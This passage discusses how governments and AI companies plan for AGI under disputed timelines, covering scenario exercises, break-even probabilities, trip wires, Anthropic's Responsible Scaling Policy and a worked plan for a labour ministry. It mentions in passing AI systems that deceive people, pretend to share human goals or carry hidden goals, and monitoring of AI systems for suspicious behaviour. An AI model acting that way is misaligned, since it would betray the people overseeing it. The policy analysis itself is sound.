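AI companies have begun running their own exercises. Tom's Hardware, citing an October 2026 Axios article, reports in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* that OpenAI, Anthropic and others are working through scenarios in which AI disrupts banking, the internet, power or water. Many in the industry reportedly expect a major incident within six to 12 months.

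In *The Day After 2*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson (2026) objects that cyber policy has followed this script for thirty years. RAND took the phrase "the day after" from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. It used the phrase in the early 1990s to name a planning method, which it soon applied to cyberattacks. In a scenario published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

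Lawson thinks the script is built on the assumptions that catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only fear will make Washington act. Journalists then report the exercise as evidence of the threat, reasoning that serious people wouldn't rehearse something that wasn't coming. Lawson also sees company exercises as a kind of marketing aimed at Congress, which Axios reported the companies were "racing to educate".

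This is a good objection to how people use exercises, and it fits Derek Koehler's finding that imagining an outcome tends to make it seem more likely. Interests also matter outside companies. RAND's Robot Insurgency work drew on gifts from philanthropists, such as Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on AI risk, although RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

Lawson agrees that contingency planning is important, and officials can rehearse a disaster without assuming it is likely, just as people hold fire drills without predicting a fire. Pam's planners found real gaps that Katrina then exposed, and those gaps would have been just as real if the storm had turned away. Lawson's history should instead affect estimates of how likely a cyber catastrophe is, and therefore how much to spend. It is still imperfect evidence about AI, because attackers in 1996 had nothing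 like today's models.

The companies' expectation of an incident within a year is a separate claim, which they should support with evidence about AI, not by pointing out that they have rehearsed for one. A legislator invited to such an exercise could ask the organisers to include a future without a catastrophe, as the Canadians did, and to say which of their proposals would still be worth funding.

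### A game for the benefits office

The labour ministry could run a two-hour game about its own claims system. In the first turn, AI has taken over much office work and claims have doubled. In the second, the finance ministry refuses to release emergency money until it sees proof that the claims are genuine. Someone from the real finance ministry should play that part, because labour ministry staff would be tempted to approve the money.

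The people who buy the software and write the payment rules should play too. Before they leave, they could draft the first page of the emergency rules, and the ministry could give one of them the time and money to write the rest. Otherwise, they would have to fit the work around whatever was urgent the following week.

A year later, the ministry could run the game again with different players and give them only the plans that exist. If the new players also ask for emergency payment rules, that would suggest the first game didn't lead to any.

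## Choosing actions and triggers when timelines are disputed

Unlike players in a game, a ministry has to choose which steps to pay for, even though its staff will disagree about when AGI is coming. For many steps, they only need to agree that the chance of AGI by a given date is above some fairly low figure, which they can work out from what the step costs and what it would save.

### The break-even probability

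Suppose the labour ministry could train a reserve of temporary caseworkers, made up of retired staff and people from other offices, and keep it ready until the end of 2029. The reserve costs C. If AGI arrives in that time and claims double, the reserve avoids a loss of L, mostly from late and wrong payments. Let p be the chance that this happens. For a ministry that simply weighs expected costs, the reserve is worth training if p × L > C. Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability:

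p* = C / L.

With C at €10 million and L at €200 million, p* is 5%. Suppose two officials disagree about p. Weber puts it at 8% and expects the reserve to save €16 million on average, while Costa puts it at 60% and expects €120 million. Both figures are more than the €10 million cost, so both officials should vote for the reserve. Finding out which of them is right wouldn't change what the ministry does.

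Someone who put the chance at 3% should vote against the reserve, so timelines still matter. But whether the chance is above or below 5% is a much narrower question than when AGI will arrive, and a sceptic can answer it without becoming less sceptical.

### Where the calculation breaks down

L is usually the least reliable estimate, because nobody has run a benefits office after AGI. The officials can partly avoid this problem by calculating how large L must be to justify the reserve. At 8%, the reserve is worth its cost if it avoids a loss of more than €125 million, and at 60%, more than about €17 million. Weber only needs to know whether L is above €125 million, and the people who handle claims can help judge that.

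L should also include only the loss that the step would avoid. Mass unemployment might cost the country €50 billion, but the reserve of caseworkers would reduce only the part caused by slow payments, since it can't restore people's jobs.

The formula also ignores what else the money could do. Suppose the ministry could spend the same €10 million on fraud checks that would certainly save €20 million, a net gain of €10 million. The reserve then has to beat that gain, so

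p × 200 − 10 > 10,

which means p must be above 10%. Costa would still choose the reserve, and Weber would now choose the fraud checks. At that point they really do disagree about timelines, and no arithmetic will help them.

Very large losses cause a different problem, because almost every proposal then passes the test, including ones that contradict each other. If someone sets L at €10 trillion, for a catastrophe that wrecks the world economy, a €10 million step is worth taking at a probability of one in a million. Sarma and colleagues warn that an advocate can defend any extra spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The multiplication is correct, but the advocate would have to show that the step lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and nobody can measure so small a change. A ministry would do better to set a fixed budget for unlikely disasters and make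 the proposals compete for it.

### For and against assuming AGI is close

Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument for planning as if AGI will come soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise, and everyone would see who had failed to prepare. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will only have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which it could use anyway.

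The argument against early action is that people underrate the harm from preparing too much, because it is spread out and delayed. Besides favouring large firms, premature rules could obstruct developers who share their models openly, which would concentrate power in a few laboratories. They could also severely weaken defensive tools built on today's AI.

The case for assuming short timelines is convincing for testing and monitoring, its own examples, but not for hiring thousands of permanent caseworkers, who would have little to do if AGI came in 2050. Officials fear a failure more when people would know whom to blame, but that doesn't make the failure any worse for the public.

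Sarma and colleagues leave the dispute over timelines open and recommend looking for actions that help across scenarios. For other actions, their advice depends on the subject. Security measures should be tied to what AI can demonstrably do and planned for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue whatever people believe about timelines, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for workers can mostly wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible.

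### Steps that don't depend on the date

Unlike a robust action, a timeline-contingent action makes sense only if AI advances at a certain pace. The break-even formula can express the difference. If a step also saves B when AGI doesn't arrive, it is worth taking when

p × L + (1 − p) × B > C.

If both L and B are larger than C, the step is worth taking at any probability. For example, emergency payment rules might cost €1 million to write and save €3 million in the next ordinary recession, so Weber, Costa and someone who thinks AGI is impossible can all support them. The reserve of caseworkers has a B of roughly zero, so it is timeline-contingent even though Weber and Costa both want it.

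The economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) similarly conclude that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. They analysed what AI could do to American public finances, using scenarios that combine faster growth, greater inequality, lost jobs and a larger share of income for owners of capital.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for the US government, separates economic measures that are valuable whatever happens from those that depend on the severity of the disruption. The first group includes better labour statistics, analysts who can interpret them, and unemployment insurance systems that can expand quickly. At about 5% unemployment, the paper proposes training grants, wage insurance and incentives for firms to retain staff. At 10%, the priority becomes larger unemployment benefits. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, the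 paper suggests, with less certainty, new taxes and perhaps a basic income. Anthropic has an interest in how governments respond because it sells the technology that might put people out of work, but a ministry can use this structure without adopting the policies.

Options, such as a software contract with the right to double capacity later, fall between robust steps and large bets. Schoemaker and Phadnis give the example of a factory that would be an excellent investment if demand grew but a bad one in a recession. The company could build it in stages, or sign contracts to sell any capacity it doesn't need. Options look inferior to a manager who considers only one future, because in that future the company either pays for flexibility it never uses or builds too slowly.

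They also describe a chemical producer, Alchemy, that sorted its plans this way. Around 2011 its managers tested their Asian supply chain against four scenarios and prioritized initiatives that would work in several. By mid-2014 those initiatives had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending the ones that suited only one scenario.

That is encouraging evidence that robust plans survive, but it doesn't show that they were better plans. Managers may also drop a single-scenario plan because its scenario hasn't happened yet, which is the wrong reason to drop a plan that serves as insurance. A ministry that took only robust steps might end up with cheap improvements but no way to cope if claims doubled. Some robust steps are also slow. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time.

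### How long the warning has to be

Anyone who proposes waiting for clearer evidence is assuming that the evidence will come early enough. Waiting is safe only if

warning > time to notice and decide + lead time,

where the warning runs from the first clear signal to the moment the harm begins, and the lead time runs from deciding on a step to having it work.

Suppose the ministry waits for unemployment claims to rise before it expands its software. The figures come out two months late, the minister takes a month to decide, and the expansion takes 12 months, so the extra capacity arrives 15 months after claims start to rise. That is soon enough if claims take two years to double, but ten months late if they double in five months, as in the committee's scenario for 2030.

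This is why Sarma and colleagues qualify their advice to wait for visible effects before helping workers. A government can wait to pay larger benefits, but finding the money, expanding training programmes and making benefits portable between jobs take years of legal and administrative work. Anthropic's unemployment thresholds have the same limitation. A government could use them to decide when to start paying, but a ministry that waited for 10% unemployment before modernising its software would start too late.

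If the warning is too short, the ministry can look for an earlier indicator, make the step faster or do part of it now. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if AI capabilities change rapidly in the late 2020s, and recommend following several imperfect signals at once. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, has done something similar for other technologies. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that every quarter 15 experts rated about 20 signals in each of five categories. The agency narrowed these to the 20 or 30 most relevant, which the experts then debated with managers. Through this system, the agency noticed a slowdown in companies' use of radio tags for tracking goods and adjusted its plans sooner.

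### Triggers and trip wires

People can notice a signal and still misread it. On 7 December 1941, the captain of an American submarine returning to port heard muffled explosions on shore and told a fellow officer that they must be blasting a new road to Honolulu. Schoemaker and Phadnis use this story to show how people fit a warning into the world they expect. Agreeing on a trigger in advance guards against this, because people decide what a signal will mean before they see it.

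Sarma and colleagues want triggers to be concrete. They suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against letting these indicators set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically in response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

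The two recommendations are compatible, since reopening a plan is a much smaller commitment than carrying it out. The history is weak evidence against trip wires, though. Governments hadn't promised to act when a model passed a bar exam, so their inaction doesn't show whether they would keep such a promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments for AI companies, argues for them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or regulator commits to requiring certain protections if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if those protections aren't in place. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that users can't get this help and that terrorists can't steal the model.

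People with different timelines can sign the same conditional commitment. Someone who expects the capability soon thinks the protections will follow soon, while someone who expects it in 50 years, or never, thinks the company has agreed to little more than running some tests. A company can also plan backwards from the date it expects the capability, so that it hires security staff early enough. Because tests can't identify the exact moment a capability appears, the commitment can include a buffer that requires the company to act when a model gets close.

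Karnofsky acknowledged that the science of testing was young, that voluntary promises wouldn't hold back companies with a fortune at stake, and that commitments suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Commitments might therefore be a poor fit for a gradual loss of jobs. They would suit a sudden loss better, but the ministry would have less warning.

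The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what triggers a careful person would have written in 2020, such as AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of these triggers, so companies should pause as if they had signed such commitments. Someone writing triggers afterwards can easily choose ones that AI has already met, so the post doesn't prove that anyone broke a reasonable promise. It does suggest that people easily get used to things they would once have called alarming.

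### What a company learned from its own triggers

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an appraisal by the research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy, which separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version drops the implied promise that Anthropic would pause unilaterally if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

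Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought.

Karnofsky's main reason is that there is a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had once imagined a single threshold that would alarm the world when it was crossed. He now expects that a company that paused in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

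The later thresholds also put pressure on the people who judged whether models had crossed them, because saying yes could have forced Anthropic to stop work while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He was defending a change that he had pushed for and that suits his employer, but his account of the pressure is more believable because it is unflattering to the company.

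Karnofsky believes that the old policy got Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because staff in many departments knew that the company had publicly promised this. That goal was ambitious but achievable, unlike protecting models from the best-resourced governments within a couple of years. The second goal led people either to attempt desperate projects or to make small improvements and hope for the best.

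GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That assessment seems fair, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives outsiders false reassurance, and one that it can revise when it becomes inconvenient gives them little reassurance.

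### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its remaining thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that either of two developments would meet it. One is a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the company either observes or expects, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

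METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published two reviews a few days before the announcement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the general trend, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers what Anthropic had said in August.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
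| August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares | The company may not notice an acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amended prospectus | This has already happened to the company, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's reviews | Progress is about twice as fast as before, and models may have crossed the threshold by mid-July |
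| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its new model, Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries don't contradict each other, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

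METR calculated that the private figures behind the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that models hadn't crossed the threshold in July. But nobody can measure progress that precisely, and METR's estimate for the later period also has a wide margin of error. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A trigger whose consequences change completely between 1.97 and 2.00 encourages people to argue over differences too small to measure.

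The cause is uncertain too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Allowing the company to act on what it expects was sensible, because test scores reveal faster progress only after the research that produced it is finished. A threshold that required observed progress would have been triggered late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a measurement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models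 the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

It is also unclear how much difference the trigger made. The policy includes plans to record all critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test models more systematically for hidden goals. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and it had said that it couldn't commit to following its stricter recommendations for the industry on its own. Still, without the threshold, investors and the public might not have learned that the company expected its research to double in speed.

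### A plan for the labour ministry

By December 2026, the labour ministry's officials have answered separately for AGI arriving in January 2028, in January 2035 and never, treating each future as certain in turn. The 2028 case stands for any arrival before 2030. Weber gives the three futures probabilities of 8%, 32% and 60%, while Costa gives them 60%, 30% and 10%.

They consider four steps, two of which are alternative ways to buy a new benefits system, either with an option to double its capacity later or with double capacity from the start. The table shows each step's savings minus its costs, in millions of euros, compared with not taking the step. All the figures are invented.

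| Step | Lead time | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | No AGI | Weber's average | Costa's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write emergency payment rules | 6 months | +60 | +20 | +2 | +12 | +42 |
| Train a reserve of caseworkers until 2029 | 9 months | +190 | −10 | −10 | +6 | +110 |
| Order a system with an option to expand | 3 years | +40 | +100 | −10 | +29 | +53 |
| Order a system with double capacity | 3 years | +80 | +10 | −120 | −62 | +39 |

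Each average is the sum of the three results, weighted by the official's probabilities. For Weber, the expandable system averages 0.08 × 40 + 0.32 × 100 − 0.60 × 10, or about 29. A system ordered now would be two years late if AGI came in 2028, but it would still help clear the backlog.

Weber and Costa choose the same actions. Both would write the rules, train the reserve and order the expandable system. Costa expects to gain from double capacity as well, but prefers the expandable system because it does better on average. Someone would have to be roughly 70% sure that AGI will come in 2028 to choose double capacity. The ministry therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute about timelines before acting, unless someone in the dispute is that confident.

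The payment rules are robust because they bring a gain in all three futures. The expandable system loses €10 million if AGI never comes, so it is robust only if the ministry finds that loss acceptable. The reserve is the most fragile choice. The payment rules would already prevent some late payments, so the reserve might avoid a loss of only €150 million, which raises its break-even probability to about 7%. If it avoided a loss of only €100 million, the break-even probability would be 10%, and Weber should withdraw support. Before funding the reserve, the ministry could give some retired caseworkers old claims and count how many they process correctly in a week.

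The ministry also has to decide when to use its option to expand. Every quarter, the national statistics office asks the 100 largest employers of office staff how many posts they plan to cut in the next 18 months, because unemployment claims would give too little warning if jobs disappeared quickly. The ministry expands if planned cuts reach 10%. The survey takes two months, the decision takes one and the expansion takes 12, so the ministry needs 15 months' warning. The survey gives it 18, provided that the employers know their own plans and report them honestly.

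When the survey figure reaches 10%, Jana Novak, the director who buys the ministry's software, has a month to order the expansion or publish her reasons for declining. This is a compromise between the two sides of the argument about trip wires, because Novak can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw but can't quietly do nothing. The statistics office runs the survey because it doesn't pay for the expansion and so has less reason than Novak to report a figure just under 10%.

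The plan names Novak because a department can neglect a task without any particular person being responsible. If she leaves, her successor has to sign for the task. Congress used a deadline for a similar purpose in the US defence act for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to look ahead at advanced AI, including AGI, and to report by 31 January 2027. With a deadline, legislators at least know when to start asking questions.

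Some parts of the ministry's plan have much better support than others:

| Part of the plan | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Answering for each future separately | Evidence from experiments, though none of them tested officials |
| The break-even formula | Arithmetic, if the ministry is willing to weigh expected costs |
| Costs and lead times | Evidence from suppliers and past purchases |
| The probabilities | Judgement, on which experts differ widely |
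| The savings | Judgement, which a trial with old claims could improve |
| Preferring robust steps and options | Mostly judgement, with some support from cases such as Alchemy |
| Outside measurement and a response the ministry can afford | Judgement, informed by one company's experience |
| A named owner with money | Evidence from emergency exercises whose follow-up stalled |
| The 10% trigger | Judgement |

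The trigger is one of the easier parts to improve. The statistics office could start the survey in 2027, three years before the new system is ready, and compare the cuts employers planned with the cuts they made. If employers routinely plan to cut 10% of their office posts and then cut 2%, Novak should raise the trigger level before it sets off an unneeded expansion.
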